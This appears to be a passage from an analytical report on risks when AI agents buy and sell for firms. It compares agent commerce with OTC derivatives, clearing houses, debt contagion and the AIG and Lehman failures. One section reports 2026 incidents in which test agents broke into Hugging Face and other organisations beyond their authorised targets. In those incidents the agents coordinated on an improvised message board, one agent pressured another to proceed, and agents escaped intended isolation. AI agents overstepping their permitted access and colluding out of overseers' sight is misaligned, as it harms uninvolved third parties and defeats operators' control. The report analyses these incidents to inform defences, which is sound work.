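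Technical spread and persuasion need different defences. Separate credentials and isolated tools reduce technical spread, and so can running agents on different models, because an attack written for one model often fails on another. But a false claim about a standard targets the task of buying valves, so it may work on many models. Nagaraj and Lee recommend countering persuasion by marking which text comes from an agent's own principal, preventing another agent's request from carrying the principal's authority, and limiting which agents can message each other. Dividing technical systems into isolated groups is not enough if agents can still message across the boundaries. If the persuasion ratio alone is 1.2, a large outbreak reaches at least 31% of agents however many groups there are.

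### Agents that reached other organisations in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the production programs that process datasets there. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

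OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands launched had communicated through an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. These counts are approximate. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had three investigators at OpenAI for a total of six days, and they read more than a thousand very long transcripts by relying heavily on AI tools that METR describes as often unreliable.

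Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarises Hugging Face's later findings, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they got in. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

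In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to a test in which agents were doing the same, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

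The break-in led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that in six of those runs, Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, the agents extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software that an agent had published ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company that the agent had not targeted. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July, so at least one went unnoticed for twelve weeks or more. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed either.

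These incidents happened in tests, not in commerce. The agents had instructions to break into computer systems, although not these ones, and ran without the safeguards that the companies put on released products. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for about 5% of the activity. The rate of six runs in 141,006 therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a buying agent would do anything similar. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about detecting it. Neither claim has independent support here, since Greenblatt, who took part in METR's investigation, notes that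 it did not examine how well safeguards work.

The incidents show that an operator can be wrong about what its agent is able to do. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. A manufacturer could make the same kind of mistake by giving its agent a tool meant for reading a supplier's catalogue that can also edit it. The harm also reached organisations that had no part in the tests. Ordering the wrong valves is different from breaking into a system, but it can also harm a firm that has never dealt with the agent.

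The Hugging Face attack also gives evidence that agents can persuade one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concluded that agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents". In its example, one agent stopped to consider whether running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The agents ran mostly on one model and had similar tasks, so the example reveals little about how easily a supplier's agent could persuade a buyer's agent, which has different interests.

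The difficulty of the tasks is a more ordinary cause, and it may carry over better to purchasing. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Purchasing departments often issue impossible orders, such as 1,000 valves by Friday at a price no supplier will accept. Nobody has shown that a buying agent would break rules to fill such an order, but a firm can easily reduce the risk by letting its agent report that the order can't be filled.

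### Narrow permissions and what they cost

One objection is that a buying agent doesn't need all these tools. The manufacturer could let it search for suppliers, exchange messages and place orders up to $42,000, but not give it access to the schedule, the safety file or the customer list. Security engineers call this least privilege, and Qi and colleagues include it among the standard parts of an agent system, along with sandboxes (closed environments where an agent can run code without affecting anything outside).

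With those permissions, the wrong rating could still get into the order and the castings, but only a person could pass it on from there. A planner would book the assembly, a quality engineer would fill in the safety file, and a salesperson would write to the customers. Any of them might notice the 25 bar figure, but the quality engineer is the most likely to, because they have to enter the rating in the file.

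Like the limits in a payment mandate, the $42,000 cap would catch an extra zero in the quantity but not a wrong rating. It also doesn't restrict what an agent tells other firms. The buying agent could send a confidential drawing to a supplier it has not vetted without spending any money.

Limiting an agent's permissions also creates work for people. Suppose the manufacturer places 200 orders a month, and each needs three updates that take a person ten minutes apiece. If the agent isn't allowed to make those updates, staff have to spend 100 hours a month on them, and they will sometimes make copying errors. Qi and colleagues note that extra safeguards can prevent catastrophic failures but may make an agent less useful or more expensive. OpenAI faced this trade-off in its test environment, where some tasks needed web browsing or the ability to install software, so it adjusted the restrictions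 to the task to balance security with usefulness.

Even a narrow permission can allow more than the firm granting it expects. METR reports that agents could post to the main message board with only the permissions they needed to install software packages. The firm has to consider everything a tool makes possible, which is harder than listing the tasks it wants done.

It helps to separate actions the firm can undo from those it can't. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, checks that come after an irreversible action don't change the harm, however strict they are. In one illustrative run, average harm in the worst 5% of cases stays at about 0.30 regardless of how much later review there is, on a scale where 1 means that every agent has caused a catastrophe. Removing the dangerous ability entirely lowers it to 0.01, and isolating agents from the shared fault also lowers it. Much of this result follows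 from the assumption that review comes too late, but it does indicate that a check has to come before an irreversible action. Requiring a person's approval before the action counts as prevention, because the agent cannot complete the action alone.

For the valves, that suggests letting the agent change the production schedule, which a planner can restore from yesterday's copy. The agent could draft the safety record and the customer notice, but a person would need to approve both, as well as any payment in stablecoin. Approvers have to compare each draft with its source, because an engineer who signs the safety file just because it shows the expected 40 bar would miss a different figure in the source.

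Limits also work better in ordinary code than in an agent's instructions. Wang and Saxena simulated a stock market with 400 trading agents whose behaviour they copied from three language models. One fake headline caused a crash in every run. Hard loss limits and automatic halts outside the model removed the effect, because neither needed the model to recognise that something was wrong. They also examined seven published code releases for trading agents, and none enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These were academic releases with no code for placing real orders, so commercial systems may do better. Firms can use ordinary code to enforce any limit they can express as a number or a list, such as a spending cap or a set of approved suppliers.

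A firm might try to get both safety and convenience by using several narrow agents, one for buying, one for scheduling and one for writing to customers. None of them can do much alone. But if the scheduling agent accepts any request from the buying agent, the wrong order still changes the schedule, and the customer agent then announces the new date. Together the three can do everything the single broad agent could. To prevent this, the planner has to decide in advance which changes the buying agent may request, and the scheduling agent has to check each request against those limits.

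## Private bilateral markets as the closer analogy

Many financial contracts are traded over the counter, which means that two parties agree terms privately instead of trading on an exchange. One of them is usually a dealer, meaning a bank or trading firm that buys and sells on its own account. Suppose the pension fund wants 17 years of protection against falling interest rates, in amounts that match the pensions it will owe. No exchange lists such a contract, so the fund asks three banks for quotes and bargains with the cheapest. It then signs an interest-rate swap, in which the two sides exchange payments that depend on how interest rates move.

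The valve order resembles this swap more than it resembles the fund's share order.

| | Share order on an exchange | Custom swap with a bank | Valve order between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the other side | The exchange matches orders | The fund asks a few banks | The buying agent writes to suppliers |
| Price | Public order book | Private quotes and bargaining | Private quotes and bargaining |
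| Terms | Identical for every share | A standard contract with negotiated amounts and dates | Drawing, rating and delivery date, partly in free text |
| Dependence on the other side | About a day, with a clearing house in between | Up to 17 years | Weeks |
| Who sees all of a firm's deals | Its clearing house, for trades on that market | The firm, and regulators that collect swap reports | The firm, if it adds them up |

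Custom terms also make a deal hard to undo. The fund can sell its shares to anyone, but few other firms would want its swap, or valves built to the manufacturer's drawing.

### How search sets the price

In a private deal, the price depends on what each side could do instead. Duffie, Gârleanu and Pedersen (2005), in *Over-the-Counter Markets*, built a model of this. Investors trade an asset that pays a steady income. Now and then an owner needs cash, and holding the asset becomes costly until the need passes. The owner cannot sell immediately and has to wait for a chance meeting with a dealer or another investor. When two sides meet, they bargain, and the price falls between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay:

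price = seller's limit + *q* × (buyer's limit − seller's limit),

where *q* is the seller's share of the bargaining power, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the valve supplier would rather wait for another customer than sell below $36, and the manufacturer would rather keep looking than pay more than $44. With equal bargaining power, they settle on $40. If the buying agent could reach three more suppliers within a minute, it would have less reason to pay $44, and its limit might fall to $41. The price would then fall to $38.50, even if the agent never contacted the other three. Each side's limit depends on the deals it expects to find later, which depend on everyone else's limits, so the model solves for all the limits together.

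Its main result concerns the spread, the gap between the price at which a dealer sells and the price at which it buys. The spread narrows when investors can find each other more easily, or can find other dealers. In the version where investors trade only with dealers,

spread = *zc* / (*i* + *k* + *m*(1 − *z*)).

Here *z* is the dealer's share of the bargaining power, *c* is the yearly cost of holding the asset while short of cash, *i* is the interest rate, *k* is the combined rate at which the need for cash arises and passes, and *m* is the number of dealers an investor meets per year. Duffie and colleagues work through an example with *z* = 0.8, *i* = 0.05 and *k* = 1.1. With those values, and with *c* set at $1 for an asset worth at most $20, an investor who meets one dealer a year faces a spread of 59 cents. The spread falls to 25 cents with ten dealers a year and to 4 cents with a hundred.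 Investors in the model still trade with the first dealer they meet, but they get a better price because they could refuse and soon meet another.

If the dealer has all the bargaining power, *z* is 1 and the term with *m* disappears, so the spread stays at 87 cents however many meetings there are. An agent that cannot refuse an offer gives the other side this power. Buying agents in Microsoft's simulated market usually took the first proposal they received. A supplier that knows a customer's agent behaves this way can charge as if it had no competitors.

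Investors with faster access to dealers also get narrower spreads than slower investors in the same market, and under some conditions the slower ones stop trading. Similarly, a small manufacturer with a weak agent might pay $43 for a valve that a larger manufacturer buys for $38, and neither would see the other's price.

The model only partly fits a negotiation over valves. It assumes that every unit of the asset is identical and that both sides know when a trade would benefit them, so they agree at once. Agents trading valves hide their limits from each other, so a negotiation can stall. Because valves differ, the agents can also agree on a good price for the wrong valve.

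### What cheaper search changes

Agents could make search much cheaper. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the cost of using markets shapes what firms do for themselves. Suppose the manufacturer can make its own gaskets for $2.00 each. An outside firm would charge $1.80, but finding that firm, bargaining with it and checking its work takes $500 of staff time per thousand gaskets. Buying therefore costs $2.30 per gasket, so the manufacturer makes them. If an agent cuts the $500 to $50, buying costs $1.85, so the manufacturer buys them instead and depends on one more company.

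Agents also change how firms bargain, because computing power limits agents more than time does. According to Shahidi and colleagues, agents can start negotiations earlier, run many at once and continue them for longer. Their chapter gives the example of an agent that starts bargaining in January 2026 over rentals for summer 2027.

If every firm does this, suppliers will be overwhelmed with inquiries. For example, if 500 manufacturers each ask 40 suppliers for a quote instead of 3, the suppliers receive 20,000 inquiries instead of 1,500, for the same number of orders. Employers already have this problem with job applications written by AI, and Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for messages or limiting them. Suppliers might also answer known customers first, which would push firms back towards the few partners they started with. Easier search could therefore give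 firms many more counterparties, or it could just leave more of their inquiries unanswered.

It may not equalise prices either. The internet largely didn't, though many economists expected it to. Sellers can make their prices harder to compare, and better matching can let them charge more for the product that suits a buyer best.

The outcome also depends on whose agent does the searching. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that the user brings from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends out and which may favour the platform. Duffie and colleagues give a reason to worry about the second kind. When a monopolist dealer with all the bargaining power meets investors more often, its spread widens because it has already arranged most of the useful trades, leaving investors few others to trade with directly. A platform whose agent handled most valve purchases could gain the same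 power. Platforms can also try to keep other agents out. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, reports that in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon. However, Shahidi and colleagues write mainly about consumers, and offer predictions from economic theory more than measurements of agents.

### How one missed payment becomes several

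More counterparties also means more firms that owe each other money. A counterparty failure occurs when the other side does not pay or does not deliver. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to work out who pays what when several firms' debts depend on each other. The rule is that each firm pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

payment = min(debts owed, own cash + payments received).

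Let A be the manufacturer, B the valve supplier, C the foundry and D the merchant that sells the foundry its metal. A owes B $40,000 but can pay only $16,000. B owes C $30,000 and holds $8,000 in cash. C owes D $25,000 and holds $5,000.

| Payment | Amount owed | A pays $16,000 and B holds $8,000 | A pays $16,000 and B holds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | $40,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| B to C | $30,000 | $24,000 | $16,000 |
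| C to D | $25,000 | $25,000 | $21,000 |

In the third column, B has $24,000 and pays all of it to C. C then has $29,000, so it still pays D in full. The shortfall stops at C because B and C both had money to spare. If A had paid in full, B would have kept $18,000 after paying its debt and C would have kept $10,000. A's shortfall of $24,000 takes all of B's $18,000 and $6,000 from C.

Without B's cash, C receives $16,000 and has only $21,000 for D. B now absorbs $10,000 of the shortfall, C absorbs $10,000, and D, which might never have heard of the manufacturer or its agent, loses the remaining $4,000.

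A chain of debts is easy to solve from one end to the other, but debts can also run in loops, where what A can pay depends on what D pays A. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. Their efficient method for finding it is to assume at first that everyone pays in full, find the firms that cannot, reduce their payments and check again. In the last column, A fails in the first round, B in the second and C in the third, so the rounds show which firms fail only because others did.

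The conditions exclude some odd cases that could matter for automated payments. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) describes two solvent banks that owe each other the same amount and have just enough cash for their other bills. Both debts clear if both banks pay, but both banks default if each waits for the other. Two purchasing agents instructed to pay only after their own customers have paid could get stuck in the same way, until a person or a netting arrangement cancels the debts.

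In the valve chain, the losses always add up to the original $24,000. Real defaults cost more because lawyers charge fees and machines stand idle. Acemoglu and colleagues include one such cost, which arises when a firm that runs short has to abandon a project early and recovers only part of its value, or none.

### Whether more links help

If the supplier sells to ten manufacturers instead of one, a single customer's default costs it much less, but any of the ten could default. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the effect of such links depends on the size of the loss.

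They compare networks of equally large banks, each of which owes the others as much as they owe it. Each bank also has outside bills, such as wages and taxes, that it must pay before its debts to other banks. Whatever remains after those bills is its cushion. With *n* banks and one initial loss, the critical size of the loss is

*n* × cushion.

In this example, ten firms each have a $5,000 cushion and each owe the others $100,000 in total. The critical loss is $50,000. The table shows how many firms cannot pay in full when one firm loses less or more than that.

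| Pattern of debts | Failures after a $38,000 loss | Failures after a $60,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ring: each firm owes only the next | 7 | 10 |
| Dense: each firm owes all others equally | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, dense inside each | 5 | 5 |

After the $38,000 loss, the firm uses its own $5,000 and falls $33,000 short. In the dense network, nine creditors lose about $3,667 each, which their cushions cover. In the ring, one creditor takes the whole $33,000, passes on $28,000, and so on until the eighth firm absorbs the last $3,000. After the $60,000 loss, the shortfall is $55,000. In the dense network, each of the nine creditors loses about $6,111, so they all fail. The two separate groups do better because the damage can't cross between them. This protects the other five firms, but the failed firm's workers and the tax office bear more of the loss.

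Several simultaneous losses have the same effect as one large loss. If two of the ten firms lose $38,000 each, their combined loss exceeds the network's $50,000 in cushions, and the dense network fails completely. A common shock that makes many buying agents order the wrong parts could therefore cause a network to fail even if it would survive any one of those mistakes.

These results depend on large debts. If the firms owed each other very little, failures would not spread in any of the three patterns. For a given pattern, increasing every debt by the same factor makes the network more fragile. So it matters whether a firm with ten suppliers splits its old spending among them or borrows ten times as much. Splitting is the more natural result of easier search, and it would make small failures easier to absorb.

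Acemoglu and colleagues found that when losses are large, the most dangerous firm is the one closest to all the others, which isn't necessarily the largest. Closeness depends on how many chains of debt connect two firms and how much of each firm's lending runs along them. Calculating it requires knowing every debt in the network, but in a private market each firm knows only its own.

### AIG in 2008

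American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts in which AIG collected regular fees and promised to cover losses on a buyer's bonds or loans. At the end of June 2008, these contracts covered about $441 billion of the supposedly safest layers of debt, including roughly $58 billion in bundles that contained subprime mortgages.

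Many contracts required AIG to hand over collateral if the insured debts lost value or if its own credit rating fell. The debts rarely traded, so AIG and its counterparties had to bargain over what the debts were worth. In July 2007 Goldman Sachs asked for $1.8 billion. AIG disputed the valuation and paid $450 million the following month. By the end of July 2008 it had posted $16.5 billion to its counterparties. On 15 September, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, three rating agencies downgraded AIG, which then estimated that it needed more than $20 billion for further collateral and termination payments. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

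AIG published the total for its swaps in its accounts, but outsiders did not know who held the contracts or how much cash AIG would owe each bank after a downgrade. AIG named its main counterparties only in March 2009. They had received about $49.5 billion in connection with the swaps in the last months of 2008, including about $11 billion for Société Générale and $8.1 billion for Goldman Sachs. A bank could check its own contract with AIG in detail and still not know that many others would demand money in the same week.

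A valve supplier could build up the same kind of hidden obligation. Suppose it can make 5,000 valves a month, and its selling agent promises 1,000 for November to each of twelve manufacturers. Each order looks reasonable to its buyer, and only the supplier could add them up to 12,000. Seller agents overcommitted in a similar way in the simulated second-hand market described earlier, where they promised one item to several buyers. Buyers can also be wrong about their own exposure. A manufacturer might split its order among three suppliers for safety without knowing that all three buy castings from one foundry.

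The manufacturer's valve purchase is far smaller than AIG's obligations, and twelve late valve deliveries would not require central bank intervention. AIG's obligations also lasted for years and grew as prices fell, while the manufacturer's debt stays at $40,000 and ends when it pays.

### Where agents differ from dealers

Derivatives dealers are few, mostly licensed, and deal with each other every day. They usually sign a master agreement, a standard contract that covers all later trades between two firms and sets out what happens if one defaults. The two firms then negotiate only the terms that change from trade to trade, such as amounts and dates. Two purchasing agents that have never dealt before may have to settle the whole contract in conversation, so their terms can be more customized than those of derivatives trades.

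A dealer that cheats a client also risks its licence and its future business, but an operator can easily replace an agent that cheats. Shahidi and colleagues point out that anyone can copy software at almost no cost, so the supply of agents is practically unlimited, and one operator can pose as many. Public registries do not yet solve this problem. Gong cites research that found many entries in registries built to a blockchain standard for agent identity were placeholders with no active agent.

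A company that sells physical goods can't easily escape a bad reputation by replacing its agent. A foundry may replace its selling agent overnight, but it still has the same furnaces, its customers remember how it dealt with them, and it remains legally responsible. An agent that sells data for a fraction of a cent may have nothing behind it except a wallet, in which case a bad reputation does its operator little harm.

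Those tiny purchases also leave the least debt. An x402 buyer pays before the data arrives, so a chain of unpaid debts cannot start there. Paying immediately for valves only moves the risk from the supplier to the buyer. A manufacturer that pays when it orders then has to trust the supplier for several weeks to deliver $40,000 of goods.

A larger weakness of the analogy is that errors do not shrink as they spread, as financial losses can. When more firms in the payment chain share the missing $24,000, each loses less. But every customer who receives a false claim about a safety standard receives the whole error, so extra links only spread it further.

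Even a large number of agents may not be very varied, because many could depend on the same few models. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which three companies accounted for 44% of all the model providers that UK financial firms named. Derivatives markets also depend on a few dealers, but everyone knows who those dealers are, whereas a buyer usually can't see which model its supplier uses.

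### Supply chains and trade credit

The supply chain is an obvious alternative to the over-the-counter analogy, since the valve purchase already belongs to one. The purchase also involves trade credit, which a seller gives when it delivers goods and waits for payment. Firms had supply chains and trade credit long before they had agents, and the payment chain above is ordinary trade credit.

In supply chains, failures can also spread from sellers to buyers. The supplier, foundry and metal merchant suffer if the manufacturer doesn't pay, but if the foundry doesn't deliver, the harm reaches the supplier, manufacturer and pump customers, and their losses may be out of proportion to the price of the castings. In February 1997, a fire destroyed the Aisin Seiki factory that made nearly all of Toyota's brake valves. The valves were cheap, but Toyota had to stop most of its production in Japan for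 several days.

The shape of the network also matters in a different way. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work on production, in which a shortage reduces output roughly in proportion. In those models, a ring is as stable as any other network in which all firms are equally connected. The danger comes from unequal connections, as when one foundry supplies half an industry. In Toyota's case, output fell more than proportionally because a car is unusable without a brake valve.

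The supply chain is therefore the better analogy for late deliveries and missing parts. The over-the-counter market helps explain how firms search and bargain, which matters more when agents switch partners often. If the manufacturer's agent reorders from the same supplier for ten years, the existing account of supply chains applies almost unchanged. An agent that searches again for every order will have shorter relationships and more varied terms, and its company's staff will know less about the firms they deal with.

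Performance failures can also turn into payment failures. Suppose that, after the mistaken order for 25-bar valves, the manufacturer can use only 400 of the 1,000 in its low-pressure pumps. It pays $16,000 for those and withholds the remaining $24,000. The supplier delivered exactly what the agent ordered, so it may well win the dispute, but that could take months. In the meantime, the supplier must pay the foundry's bill without that money.

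## Clearing houses, netting and margin

If a customer withholds $24,000, the valve supplier has to pay its foundry out of its own cash. A firm on a futures exchange rarely has this problem because its contract is with a central counterparty, which must pay it even if the firm on the other side of the original trade has failed.

### How a clearing house takes over a trade

For example, a cable maker might buy 25 tonnes of copper from a mining company on a futures exchange, at $10,000 a tonne for delivery in three months.

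1. The central counterparty replaces the trade with two. It buys the copper from the mining company and sells it to the cable maker at the same price, so neither firm depends on the other any longer. (A firm that does not belong to the clearing house trades through one that does.)
2. Both firms post initial margin, say $15,000 each. The clearing house sets the amount to cover nearly any price move in the few days it would need to sell off a failed firm's position.
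3. Every day the clearing house revalues the contract at the market price and collects variation margin from the side that lost. If copper falls to $9,900, the cable maker pays $2,500 and the clearing house passes it to the mining company. Losses therefore cannot build up for three months.
4. If the cable maker misses that payment, the clearing house still pays the mining company. It now has 25 tonnes to sell, usually at an auction among its members. If the price drops another $500 before the sale, it loses a further $12,500, and the total of $15,000 exactly uses up the cable maker's initial margin.

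When a defaulting member's margin is not enough, the clearing house draws on other money in a fixed order, which its members know in advance. The amounts below are invented and assume a default that costs $120 million.

| Order | Source of money | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The failed member's margin | $80 million | $80 million |
| 2 | The failed member's payment into the default fund | $10 million | $10 million |
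| 3 | A slice of the clearing house's own capital | $5 million | $5 million |
| 4 | The other members' payments into the default fund | $200 million | $25 million |
| 5 | Extra contributions that the clearing house can demand from the other members | $200 million | $0 |

If all of this runs out, many clearing houses can pay winning traders less than they earned or cancel contracts. The surviving members could lose their own money at step 4, so they have a reason to complain if the clearing house asks a risky firm for too little margin.

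### Three debts and one payment

Clearing also reduces how much money has to move. Suppose firm A owes B $100, B owes C $90, and C owes A $80.

| Firm | Has to pay | Will receive | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $80 | Pays $20 |
| B | $90 | $100 | Receives $10 |
| C | $80 | $90 | Receives $10 |

The three debts add up to $270. With a central counterparty, A pays the counterparty $20, and the counterparty pays B and C $10 each.

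The difference matters most if A goes bankrupt. Without netting, C has to pay $80 to A's estate now. B still owes C $90, but may wait years for whatever part of the $100 A owed it the estate can pay. With netting, the clearing house is short $20, and B and C get their money on time.

Firms can do some of this without a clearing house. A public agency in Slovenia has cancelled loops of unpaid company invoices since the early 1990s. In the example, the agency would take $80 off each of the three debts, so that A owes B $20 and B owes C $10. This requires no margin or market price, only a list of the debts, which agents could easily supply.

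The valve chain has no loop of debts to cancel. Netting could still replace its three debts, of $40,000, $30,000 and $25,000, with a single payment of $40,000 by the manufacturer, split into $10,000 for the supplier, $5,000 for the foundry and $25,000 for the merchant. But the merchant would then depend on a manufacturer it has never dealt with. It would probably agree only if somebody guaranteed the payment, as a central counterparty does.

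### Lehman Brothers in 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers had both cleared and uncleared contracts when it failed. At the London clearing house LCH.Clearnet it had about 66,000 interest-rate swaps with a face value of $9 trillion. LCH.Clearnet hedged these positions and auctioned them to other members within about three weeks. The losses used roughly a third of the margin Lehman had posted, and no other member lost money on the swaps.

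Lehman's bankrupt companies also had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts under about 6,100 private master agreements. Each counterparty had to value its own contracts, claim what it thought Lehman owed, and argue with the estate about the figure. Many of these claims took years to settle.

The comparison makes clearing look somewhat better than it was. Face value only determines the size of the interest payments, so the sum at risk was far below $9 trillion. The cleared swaps were also the most standard, and so the easiest to auction. And a clearing house protects its members partly at the expense of a failed firm's other creditors. At the Chicago futures exchange CME, rivals took over Lehman's positions at prices that cost Lehman more than $1.2 billion, according to the bankruptcy court's examiner.

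A central record can help even when there is no central counterparty. In October 2008, many people feared that sellers of credit default swaps on Lehman's debt would have to pay out up to $400 billion. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which kept a register of such swaps, counted $72 billion. After netting, about $5.2 billion changed hands.

### Where clearing adds risk

A clearing house protects itself by collecting cash from its members as margin, and it collects the most when markets are falling and cash is scarce. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, initial margin requirements worldwide rose by roughly $300 billion. On 9 March alone, clearing houses called for about $140 billion in variation margin. Even a firm with sound positions could have to sell assets quickly to meet the calls.

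The clearing house can also set margin too low, and then one trader's losses can fall on its other members. In September 2018 Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity contracts on his own account, could not meet a margin call at Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm. He had bet that the gap between Nordic and German power prices would narrow, but it widened in one day by 17 times its usual daily move. Closing his positions cost €114 million more than his collateral. Nasdaq Clearing covered €7 million of this from its own capital and took €107 million from the other members' default fund, about two thirds of the fund. The members had to refill it within days, although most had never dealt with Aas.

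A third problem arises if a clearing house handles only one product. Suppose bank A owes bank B $100 million on interest-rate swaps, and B owes A $90 million on credit default swaps. Under a master agreement, only the $10 million difference is at risk. If the two banks move just the interest-rate swaps to a clearing house, A owes the clearing house $100 million and B still owes A $90 million. In return, each bank can net its interest-rate swaps with those of every other member.

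Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out when that gain exceeds the loss. In their simplest case, *N* banks trade *K* equally risky kinds of derivative. The exposure between any two banks on any one kind is random, independent of the others and normally distributed, with standard deviation *s*. Before collateral, a bank's average exposure without a clearing house is

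(*N* − 1) × *s* × √(*K* / 2π).

If one kind moves to a clearing house, it becomes

*s* × √((*N* − 1) / 2π) + (*N* − 1) × *s* × √((*K* − 1) / 2π),

where the first term is the exposure to the clearing house and the second is what remains between the banks. The total falls only if

*K* < *N*² / (4(*N* − 1)).

With 12 banks the right-hand side is about 3.3, so clearing one kind out of three would lower the average exposure, but clearing one out of four would raise it. With four kinds, clearing one helps only if there are at least 15 banks. A kind that is much larger than the rest is more likely to be worth clearing alone. A single clearing house for all kinds does better than several separate ones.

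This third problem would probably be mild in agent commerce. The manufacturer buys from the supplier and hardly ever sells to it, so the two have few opposing debts that separate clearing could keep them from netting. The other two problems would remain. If the supplier had to post margin on every order, a sudden rise in metal prices could use up the cash it needed to buy castings.

### What protects a buyer today

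Agent commerce has no central counterparty, but buyers and sellers can use older forms of protection. The last two columns show what each would do for a manufacturer that needs 40-bar valves.

| Protection | How it works | The supplier never delivers | The agent orders 25-bar valves by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepayment | The manufacturer pays $40,000 with the order | No help to the manufacturer | No help |
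| Card payment | The manufacturer's bank can reverse the charge after a dispute (a chargeback) | Usually a refund | No refund, because the supplier sent what the agent ordered |
| Escrow | A third party holds the $40,000 until an agreed condition is met | Refund | Refund only if the condition mentions 40 bar |
| Insurance or a bond | An insurer pays for the failures that the contract lists | Payment, if listed | Payment only if the contract covers the agent's own mistakes |

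Escrow is the most flexible of these but leaves the supplier without cash while it works. The supplier must pay the foundry $30,000 before it can deliver, so it may ask for part of the money early, which brings back some of the risk that escrow removed.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares such protections across seven established fields. Builders post performance bonds, doctors carry liability insurance and online marketplaces hold payments in escrow. Only financial markets combine margin with a clearing house, and the valve order shows why that combination is hard to copy.

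Three weeks after the order, the supplier has machined half of the castings. The finished valves will be worth at least $40,000 to the manufacturer, because its pump assembly is waiting for them, but the metal might bring $3,000 as scrap. Variation margin has to be calculated from a current price every day, and nobody publishes one for a partly finished order. The two agents could negotiate a value, but AIG and Goldman Sachs tried that with debts that rarely traded and disagreed by more than a billion dollars.

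Initial margin is also hard to set. For copper, the clearing house estimates how far the price could move in the few days it needs to find another buyer. If the valve supplier fails, another firm has to study the drawing and order new castings, which could take weeks. If the manufacturer fails, there may be no other buyer for the valves at any price. Agents that trade standard units with a quoted price, such as electricity or an hour on a particular type of computer chip, could use margin much more easily.

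### Performance failure and counterparty failure

Even with a perfect price, a clearing house would not detect the wrong pressure rating. If it had covered the order for 25-bar valves, both firms could have posted margin on time, the supplier could have delivered and the manufacturer could have paid, and the clearing house would have found no fault in the trade. Its money protects against counterparty failure, so it would not cover this performance failure.

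de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, build their proposal on this distinction. One of their examples is an agent that books a hotel room with one king bed when its user wanted two queens. The room exists, the price is right and the hotel did what it promised, so the card network has no reason to reverse the charge. Card disputes, refunds and consumer law mostly ask what the seller did wrong, and here the seller did nothing wrong.

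Companies have always had employees who order the wrong thing, and they have mostly absorbed the cost. Agents could change how often this happens and how many firms make the same mistake at once. The distinction is also harder to draw in practice, because the supplier's agent may have described the valve misleadingly or failed to ask about a rating that looked odd for this customer. A court could then divide the loss between the two firms.

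### Harm that a buffer cannot offset

Nagaraj and Lee argue that the idea behind margin and bank capital does not carry over to agents at all. In banking, a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss. If a loss *X* requires a buffer of ρ(*X*) and the bank already holds cash *m*, it still needs ρ(*X*) − *m*. They identify three conditions for this subtraction to work.

- The losses share a unit. Harms from agents have no fixed rate of exchange.
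- The buffer works against every source of loss. Agents have controls such as human review, spending limits and rollback in place of capital, and these are not interchangeable. More review does not make a payment easier to reverse.
- Later money can make good the loss. A bank can replace lost dollars, but no reserve makes stolen data secret again.

They conclude that irreversible harm requires prevention, because a buffer only comes into use after the harm has happened.

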